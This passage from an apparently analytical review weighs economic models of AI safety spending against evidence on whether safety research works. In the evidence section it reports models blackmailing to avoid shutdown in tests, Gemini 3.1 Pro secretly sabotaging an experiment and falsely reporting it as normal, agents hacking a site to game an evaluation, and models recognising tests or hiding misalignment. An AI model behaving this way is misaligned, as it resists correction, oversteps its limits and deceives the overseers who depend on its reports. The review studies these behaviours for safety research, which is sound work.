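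Shulman and Thornley apply these values to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 points, saving an average of 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, discounted at 7 percent for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion, which gives a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6. If the package instead lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 points, the ratio is more than 20 at $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent. AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the cost, so neither ratio is an estimate for safety research.

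### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. (This is Charles Jones, who built the 1997 model of research returns with John Williams.) In his model, a typical person has an income y, spends x on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, and consumes the rest, c. The danger comes only once, at the end of a period of T years. The person chooses x to maximise

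u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is wellbeing from consumption during the period, and V is wellbeing over the rest of a life if humanity survives. The factor β discounts V because it comes later, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction. Spending more to reduce the risk leaves less to consume now but makes survival more likely.

The link between spending and risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × e^(−αNx)

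The risk with no spending is δ0. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, so some risk remains however much society spends. If each of N people spends x, total spending is Nx, and α sets how quickly the removable risk shrinks as that total rises. Each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the removable risk that is left, so the first dollars remove the most risk.

Since α is hard to picture, Jones asks what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on the problem. He calls this fraction ξ and sets αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ). His values are:

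| Quantity | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Initial extinction risk (δ0) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Fraction of removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

Ten million dollars is about 180 years of an average American's consumption. Jones also discounts the future at about 1 percent a year and assumes that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone who consumes half as much.

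The best level of spending satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming one more dollar. The right side is the fall in risk from spending that dollar on safety, multiplied by the discounted value of surviving. If the right side is larger, the person should spend more on safety.

In the baseline case, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. It eliminates two thirds of the removable risk, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

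Because the true values are so uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. According to Gilson (2026), he has since summarised the result as spending at least 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

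### What the first dollar buys

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. In Jones's model, the benefit-cost ratio of the first dollar is

αN × φδ0 × discounted value of life

With T at 10 and ξ at one half, αN is 6.93. The removable risk, φδ0, is 0.005. The value of life starts at 180 years of consumption, but a 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives. That and discounting reduce it to about 120. The ratio is therefore 6.93 × 0.005 × 120, or about 4.2. (Jones approximates 6.93 as 5 and gets 3.)

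With a ratio of 4.2, a funder that captures less than about a quarter of the benefit would spend nothing, even though society would want it to spend a great deal. An AI lab captures far less than a quarter. At these values, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $2,200 trillion, and Anthropic's cash amounts to 0.006 percent of that. (Its owners and staff would die too, which may matter more to them.)

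The ratio is proportional to the initial risk. If δ0 is 0.2 percent instead of 1 percent, the ratio falls to 0.83 and the best amount to spend is zero, even for a government that counts every benefit. The same happens if spending can remove only 10 percent of the risk instead of half.

### A problem with the units

The 4.2 is ten times too high, because the model includes the effect of ten years of spending but only one year of its cost. Jones measures spending against income over the ten-year period, so one year's GDP is a tenth of the total, but he measures the value of life in single years of consumption. In ten-year units, the value of life should be 12 instead of 120, which makes the ratio 0.42. Jones used the same formula and values in his slides for a July 2025 conference.

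A calculation for one person confirms the problem. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, and in the model, consumption equals GDP when nothing is spent on safety. Spending 15.8 percent of that amount each year for ten years costs about $88,000. This lowers the person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $22,000 at a discounted value of $6.7 million per life. The recommended spending therefore costs about four times what it is worth.

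The next table shows Jones's results when one value changes, with the first-dollar ratio calculated both ways.

| Change to the baseline | Jones's best spending (share of GDP) | Ratio with one year's cost | Ratio with ten years' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 4.2 | 0.42 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 1.7 | 0.17 |
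| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of removable risk | 7.2% | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of removable risk | 12.5% | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 15.5 | 1.6 |

With the full cost included, only the last row justifies any spending. By a rough estimate, fewer than a fifth of Jones's simulations would.

Safety spending may still be a good investment. If the initial risk were 10 percent, the corrected ratio would be 4.2 and optimal spending would again be 15.8 percent of GDP. If the risk were 1 percent but eliminating half of the removable part cost only a tenth of a year's GDP, optimal spending would be about 2 percent of GDP a year. That fits Jones's summary of "at least 1 percent", but his baseline assumptions don't support that summary.

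### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones assumes that someone will develop advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether anyone should. They compare a world in which consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI runs the economy and growth reaches 30 percent, but AI may kill everyone at the start. Under Growiec and Prettner's preferred assumptions, a planner acting for all of humanity would accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of extinction.

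The figure is so low partly because wellbeing has a ceiling in their preferred version, so even enormous wealth adds little to a life that is already good. The parameter θ controls how fast extra consumption loses its value. At their preferred value of 1.5, the planner would accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of extinction. At 1, wellbeing has no ceiling and the limit rises to 45 percent. At 2, the limit falls to about 0.001 percent.

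A less obvious reason is their assumption about subsistence, the level of consumption at which life has no value in the model. Their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as that, as if someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1. In their model, a year of life is worth

(C^(θ − 1) − 1) ÷ (θ − 1)

years of consumption, where C is consumption divided by the subsistence level. With C at 47,000 and θ at 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. The usual figure is about 6, according to Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Setting C to 16 gives a value of 6 and raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

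Growiec and Prettner also estimate, with θ set to 1, what people would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI development. To avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever. Because consumption in this scenario grows by 30 percent a year, this sacrifice would delay reaching any given standard of living by only about seven years, although those first seven years would be very hard. Even if the risk were 1 percent at the start and another 1 percent after 50 years, people would give up at least 10 percent of their consumption.

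They conclude that the world invests far too little in safety research. But these figures measure what eliminating the risk would be worth, and they don't include an estimate of how much of the risk research can eliminate. A patient might pay $100,000 for a cure and still be right not to give the same amount to a laboratory that has no idea how to find one.

### Paying for safety with customers' compute

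Gan's model connects research to risk. It shows how far a regulator can lower the chance of catastrophe, here a permanent loss of human control over AI, without customers losing more than a set amount. It measures that loss in compute that a lab would otherwise use to serve them, so it doesn't require putting a value on a life.

The scenario covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The lab initially uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Risk comes both from the time dangerous models are in use and from each step to a stronger model. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both kinds of risk from then on.

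Learning depends on the safety share s as follows:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab learns from the models it already runs. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up overall learning by only about a fifth.

In the main case, customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received, or about two months' worth. With that loss, the lab can raise the share of its compute used for safety research to a constant 14.8 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If the lab instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and cuts back later, customers lose the same amount but the chance falls to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early protects against everything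 that comes after. If the initial chance is 25 percent, this second approach lowers it to 14 percent.

The compute could also come from capability research. Taking it from there delays better models, which gives safety research more time but leaves customers worse off later. Under Gan's other assumptions, capability research is the cheaper source when it uses more than 64 percent of a lab's compute.

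The results would be very different if safety research were less productive. The 75 percent figure is AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower that figure to 40 percent, and acknowledges that this makes safety research productive. The main case also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months. If the danger continues, a constant safety share with the same cost to customers leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

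Gan also considers a regulator who must choose fixed shares before learning how safety research works. In the ten versions of the model where safety research doesn't advance capability, the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher with these shares than with the best constant shares Gan tested.

If safety research does advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points. Better models arrive sooner, which makes up for some of the services customers lost. The regulator could therefore have chosen more safety research, but could not have known that in advance. Finding out whether safety research advances capability would close the gap, but finding out whether it is unproductive would not. So in this model, how mixed research is classified affects how much safety a given sacrifice can achieve.

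### Disputes over lives and probabilities

All these calculations depend on probabilities that nobody can check against past frequencies. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Lashkari warns that such answers can reflect overconfidence, vivid examples and the wording of the question, and quotes critics who think the survey was framed to cause alarm. With the full cost included, Jones's first-dollar ratio rises from 0.04 to 4.2 when the initial risk rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

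Lashkari also suggests that a cautious society might choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability, rather than average the estimates. Economists call this attitude ambiguity aversion. It usually favours more spending, but only if the spending would still work in the worst case.

Another objection is that people can't pay the amounts these values imply. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones's model partly allows for this, because each remaining dollar becomes more valuable as people cut their consumption. Without that effect, his baseline would be 20.8 percent of GDP instead of 15.8. But the $10 million comes from people's choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000, and they may not value avoiding a 1 percent risk 100 times as much.

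Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved under their cautious assumptions. That is well below $7 million, but a government with a fixed budget might have cheaper ways to save lives, and it should fund those first. Health economists often apply a stricter test based on quality-adjusted life years. At $100,000 per year of life, the package is worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite, it is worth about $206 billion, which is less than it costs.

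The cost per life saved is much lower if the rest of the world is included. A fall of 0.1 points in the chance of losing 5 billion people saves 5 million lives on average, at $80,000 each. But a national government has little reason to count them all. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) points out that when a country invests in preventing extinction, other countries get much of the benefit. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so it would get about that share of the benefit in lives. Other countries could let it pay, or even take more risks with AI because someone else was working on safety.

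Chevalier looks at what governments pay to reduce the risk from asteroids, which, like AI, could kill everyone. She estimates that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defence lowered the risk to the United States by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. That saves about 4,000 of 340 million lives on average, so the country paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the value Jones's method implies. The low figure could mean that people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, which would be a reason to use a lower value. It could also mean that people find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or that governments hope someone else will pay, neither of which would justify a lower value.

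A higher one could also be justified, because extinction would prevent future people from being born. Jones tests this by adding one future generation as large as today's population. The optimal spending he calculates rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. With the full cost included, it rises from zero to about 5 percent, so in this case whether to spend anything depends on a fairly modest concern for future people.

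If every possible future person counts as much as someone alive today, almost any reduction in extinction risk justifies almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley think voters would never accept a policy based on that view. They propose that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and fund projects that mainly help future generations, such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation, only as far as people today are willing to pay for them. They calculate that Americans already alive would receive about 80 percent of the years of life their proposed package would save for Americans. Their argument works well if the benefits to people alive today are enough to justify the safety spending, which depends on how much risk each dollar removes.

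### How much risk does a dollar remove?

At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion. Before discounting, $1 billion of safety spending therefore pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.3 million. Nobody knows how to tell a project that achieves a reduction this small from one that achieves a hundredth as much.

The models make very different assumptions about how much spending reduces risk. In a $30 trillion economy, Jones's baseline implies that the first $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 9 million. Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption implies an average reduction of 1 in 400,000 per billion, and their best guess implies 1 in 80,000. Their figures also cover nuclear war and pandemics, and include catastrophes that some people survive. With the same value of life and no discounting, the benefit of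 a dollar is about $0.38 under Jones's baseline, $4.60 under the cautious assumption and $23 under the best guess. This 60-fold range is much wider than Jones's threefold range for the value of a life.

Jones guesses what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve, then uses an assumed curve to estimate the effect of smaller amounts, down to the first dollar. Safety research is still a small field, so the first billion dollars could pay for easy improvements and achieve far more than the curve implies. It could also achieve almost nothing if useful results require a much larger programme.

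Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be chosen separately from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also change that pace. If safety spending speeds up development, all of these figures may overstate how much risk it removes.

Jones ended his July 2025 slides by asking what evidence there is that spending on AI risk works. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

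## What evidence shows how much safety research reduces risk?

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train the same AI model with and without a safety method and compare how the two versions behave. These experiments show that safety research can make models behave much better in tests, but not how much the improvement cost or how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

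A funder needs evidence on how much spending adds to findings, how much those findings improve models' behavior, and how much better behavior reduces harm. Each step requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If a lab doubles its safety budget and then has fewer incidents, it may have been lucky, or its customers may have switched to easier tasks.

### How Anthropic reduced blackmail in tests

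In 2025, researchers reported that models from several labs sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had found the same kind of behaviour in checks during the training of Claude 4. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix it. Anthropic researchers led the work, so the company presumably paid for most of it.

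Researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and tested each version in three scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, sabotage of research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often each version did these things, averaged over the three scenarios.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
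| Near-copies in which the AI also gives ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last set, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the examples are quite unlike the test. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how it wants Claude to behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

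Because every version started from the same model, the differences are good evidence of cause and effect. They also show that a test score can be misleading. Training on near-copies lowered the misbehaviour rate in the three scenarios but didn't improve the model's results in a broader automated audit. Training on the advice examples improved both.

Anthropic trained only two of its released models on near-copies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on near-copies. Anthropic had also changed other training data and rewards, so the difference between the released models is weaker evidence than the experiment.

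How much credit this research deserves depends on what would have happened without it. Anthropic already knew about the problem, and training on near-copies was the obvious first response. If the company had stopped there, the rate would have been about 15 percent, so the later work deserves credit for a drop of 14 points rather than 21. If someone at the company would soon have thought of adding ethical reasons anyway, the later work deserves credit for only 2 points on this test, plus the better results in the audit.

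Even if Anthropic published the cost, nobody could calculate a rate of return from these numbers, because the blackmail was fictional and we don't know how much real harm each percentage-point reduction prevents.

### Testing models from several labs

Fixing one failure did not eliminate others. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used simulations to look for new failures in models from six developers. Some models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled data to influence a later result, or coached people to disclose confidential information.

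In one scenario, an AI agent works on a research project at an AI lab and has objected to an experiment on welfare grounds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. In the clearest case, it replaced a crucial file with zeros so that the experiment did nothing, then reported that the run was normal. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered in secret, though many interfered openly.

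Results like these don't show how much a lab's spending on safety reduces misbehavior. Twenty runs are too few to rank the models, because a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16 percent. Lynch and colleagues also refined the scenario by trying it mostly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and other models might fail in a slightly different one. Even a reliable ranking wouldn't isolate the effect of spending, because labs also differ in training data, products and model capabilities.

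It would also be hard to divide the credit for this kind of research. The team came from Anthropic, the AI Security Institute, MATS (a training programme for safety researchers) and a start-up. Finding a failure reduces risk only if a lab then fixes it.

### Why METR thinks the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was "low" as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, checked the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training.

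Splitting the risk into its parts is more useful to a funder than a bare estimate, because it shows what is keeping the risk low. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt something terrible (a 10 percent chance), to be capable of it (0.1 percent), and to get past the lab's safeguards (50 percent). The risk is then 0.005 percent, and without the safeguards it would be 0.01 percent. If the catastrophe would cost $30 trillion, the safeguards are worth $1.5 billion in expected losses avoided.

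If a later model is capable enough to succeed half the time, the same safeguards would lower the risk from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, a reduction worth $750 billion. These probabilities are invented. Safety research can therefore have a small return today and a very large one later, provided its methods still work on stronger models.

If METR is right, safety research has probably prevented little catastrophic harm so far, though it may have prevented many smaller harms. A lab can't cite today's low risk as proof that its safety spending paid off.

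METR's view is a judgement rather than a measurement. Its three reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

Limited capabilities also seem to be providing less protection. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the limits of Claude Opus 4. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from AI automating AI research was very low, because the model in question wasn't capable of it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still considered catastrophic risk low but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's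 early warning threshold.

Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low" between its two 2026 reports, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the second report, points out. A simple comparison over time would therefore show risk rising while safety research continued, but the risk might have risen faster without that research.

### Asking experts

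Economists often ask experts when measurement is impossible. The survey that Jones cites gives researchers' estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, but a funder needs to know how much that probability would change with more money. Two researchers who both put the risk at 10 percent may disagree about whether another $1 billion would halve it or do nothing.

Averaging the answers wouldn't settle much either. Suppose nine experts think $1 billion of safety research would lower the risk by 1 in a million, and one thinks it would do so by 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in a million, but the mean is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as much, because of one person's answer.

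Forecasting questions about safety spending also need careful wording. Forecasters may sensibly give a higher probability of disaster if labs double their safety budgets than if budgets stay the same, because labs might double them after seeing something alarming. A better question would specify that the extra money came from a lottery.

Bengio and colleagues drew on forecasts by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for scenarios of how AI might develop. Researchers can check such forecasts against events within a few years and give more weight to forecasters with a good record. But nobody has a record of predicting how much safety spending lowers the risk of extinction, and people who are good at forecasting test scores may not be good at predicting this.

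A cost-effectiveness model of a training programme for safety researchers has the same gap. Suppose a programme spends $2 million on 50 people. Twenty of them go into safety research, but 12 would have done so anyway, so the programme adds eight researchers. If each stays for five years, the $2 million produces 40 extra years of research at $50,000 a year, not counting salaries.

The organisers could test most of this by following applicants who narrowly missed a place. They would still have to guess how much a year of research reduces risk. Estimates from the models in the previous section differ 60-fold on what a dollar of safety spending achieves. If two analysts disagree that much about the effect of a year of research, they will disagree just as much about the effect of the programme.

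### Incidents, insurance prices and funding shocks

Real incidents can show that AI failures happen outside a simulation, but not how often they happen. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, for example, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

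The number of reported incidents depends on how safe the models are, how much people use them, and what share of failures people notice. Suppose reports triple in a year while AI agents do ten times as many tasks and the share of failures that people notice rises from 20 to 60 percent. The true failure rate has then fallen by 90 percent. To track safety with incident reports, labs would have to publish the number of tasks and plant failures to test how many their monitoring catches.

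Insurance prices could one day help us estimate how much safety research reduces risk, if insurers charge riskier labs more, as Trout suggests they can. Suppose an insurer would have to pay $1 billion after an AI disaster, and it cuts a lab's yearly premium from $5 million to $4 million when the lab adopts better monitoring. The discount suggests that the insurer thinks monitoring lowers the yearly chance of a payout by about 0.1 percentage points.

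That would still be an opinion, though one the insurer has backed with money. An insurer may also offer a discount just to win a client. And the premium doesn't reflect losses above the $1 billion limit, which the worst catastrophes would exceed.

Sudden changes in funding can show the effects of research if the changes are unrelated to risk. Fieldhouse and Mertens used such changes to study government research. AI safety had one in November 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and a charitable fund financed by its founders could no longer pay for safety projects. ChatGPT came out the same month and changed the field, so comparing safety before and after the collapse would mix up the effects of the two events. Comparing groups that lost FTX money with similar groups that never had any might work.

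Accidental gaps in safeguards can also provide evidence. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions that for eleven months the company overlooked a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological dangers. If similar requests went through with and without screening during that time, researchers could compare them to estimate how much dangerous help the classifiers normally block. This would measure the effect of only one safeguard, rather than of safety spending in general.

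### A lottery for research grants

A funder with more good proposals than it can pay for could study what extra money achieves. It could fund the best proposals as usual, reject the worst, and hold a lottery for those in between. The proposals that lost the lottery would be the comparison group.

Suppose 120 projects on training methods enter the lottery and 60 of them win $300,000 each. Two years later, all 120 teams submit their best method. An outside evaluator applies each method to a copy of the same model and measures serious misbehaviour in scenarios no team has seen. A team with nothing to submit scores zero.

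If the winners' methods lower the misbehaviour rate by 1.5 percentage points on average and the losers' by 0.5, then each $300,000 grant bought an extra reduction of 1 point on average. If the standard deviation of results across projects is 2.5 points, the standard error of that difference is about 0.46 points, so the study could just about detect an effect of this size. The lottery would cost $18 million plus testing, less than the Alignment Project has raised.

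The main bias would come from losing applicants who found money elsewhere. If a third of them got the same amount from another funder, the comparison would understate the effect, and the evaluator would have to divide the 1-point difference by two thirds to get 1.5 points. Losing applicants could also learn from the winners' published work, which is harder to correct for. The gains wouldn't all add up either, because a model that misbehaves 10 percent of the time can't improve by 60 points, even if 60 methods each remove 1 point on their own.

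Still, this would measure the return to the next dollar rather than the average return to past successes. The evaluator could repeat the tests every year on newer models to see how fast the methods go out of date. In a June progress report, METR (2026) describes how evaluators can repeat a risk assessment of a whole company at regular intervals, instead of waiting for each model's release. These assessments would show whether labs had adopted any of the winning methods.

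### Why good tests are underfunded

The lottery depends on tests that the teams can't train for, and markets may provide too few of them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a model's score on a benchmark as

score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

True quality can mean safety or capability. Validity is how well the test's questions distinguish between the best current models. A question does this best when its difficulty is close to those models' ability, and it becomes less useful once developers have trained on it. So a fixed test becomes less valid as models improve, and each replacement needs harder questions, which fewer experts can write.

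Running a test more times can average out the noise, but it doesn't remove bias. If a lab has trained a model on near-copies of the test, repeating it many times will give a precise but wrong result.

A good safety test benefits regulators, customers, rival labs and the public, but its developer can charge only some of them. Suppose spending I million dollars on a test creates benefits worth 20 × √I million dollars. The net benefit to society is greatest when spending is $100 million. A company that captures a fifth of the benefits maximises its profit by spending $4 million, or 4 percent of that amount, because each further dollar would bring it less than a dollar.

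Esposito and Zhang prove that such a shortfall arises in general, but they assume partial capture rather than measure it, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. Labs have a further reason to hold back on safety tests, since a harder test makes their own models look worse.

Publishing a test's questions would let everyone check the test, but it would also let labs train on the questions. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend secret questions that experts keep replacing, published procedures, independent management and lasting public funding.

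Labs also share too little of the evidence they already have. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) reports that researchers at AI companies read their competitors' public reports to learn about alignment training and monitoring, but the reports rarely contain enough detail to help much. She thinks outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it. That would also make it easier to tell which evaluators are good.

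### Why better test results may not mean less catastrophic risk

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common. METR (2026) warned in March that such awareness might weaken Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour.

Suspecting a test doesn't always have an obvious effect on a model's behaviour. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but with so few runs the difference means little. Models can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

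According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common safety training interventions can hide misalignment so that it appears only in particular contexts. An audit that doesn't reproduce those contexts would miss the misalignment, and the training would look successful.

Alignment researchers disagree about how much of the danger lies in such rare cases. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) explains why he remains very worried about future models, though he considers most current ones pretty well aligned. In an online discussion, *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) argued that the existential risk could exceed 10 percent even if AI systems did roughly what people intended on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that he thought most of the risk came from models with consistently bad goals.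 These are individual opinions, but the disagreement matters a lot for a funder.

Suppose current tests detect the kind of misbehaviour behind a tenth of catastrophic risk, and miss the rare or hidden misbehaviour behind the rest. Cutting the misbehaviour rate in tests from 22 to 3 percent would then lower total risk by less than 9 percent. If the tests detected the kind of misbehaviour behind nine tenths of the risk, the same improvement would lower it by 78 percent.

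More testing can only partly close this gap. A model that does something dangerous in one of every million tasks would pass a test of 1,000 runs 99.9 percent of the time. At 10 million tasks a day, it would do something dangerous about ten times a day. Ruling out a failure rate that high with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 million runs without a single failure. The model would also have to be unable to distinguish the test runs from real work.
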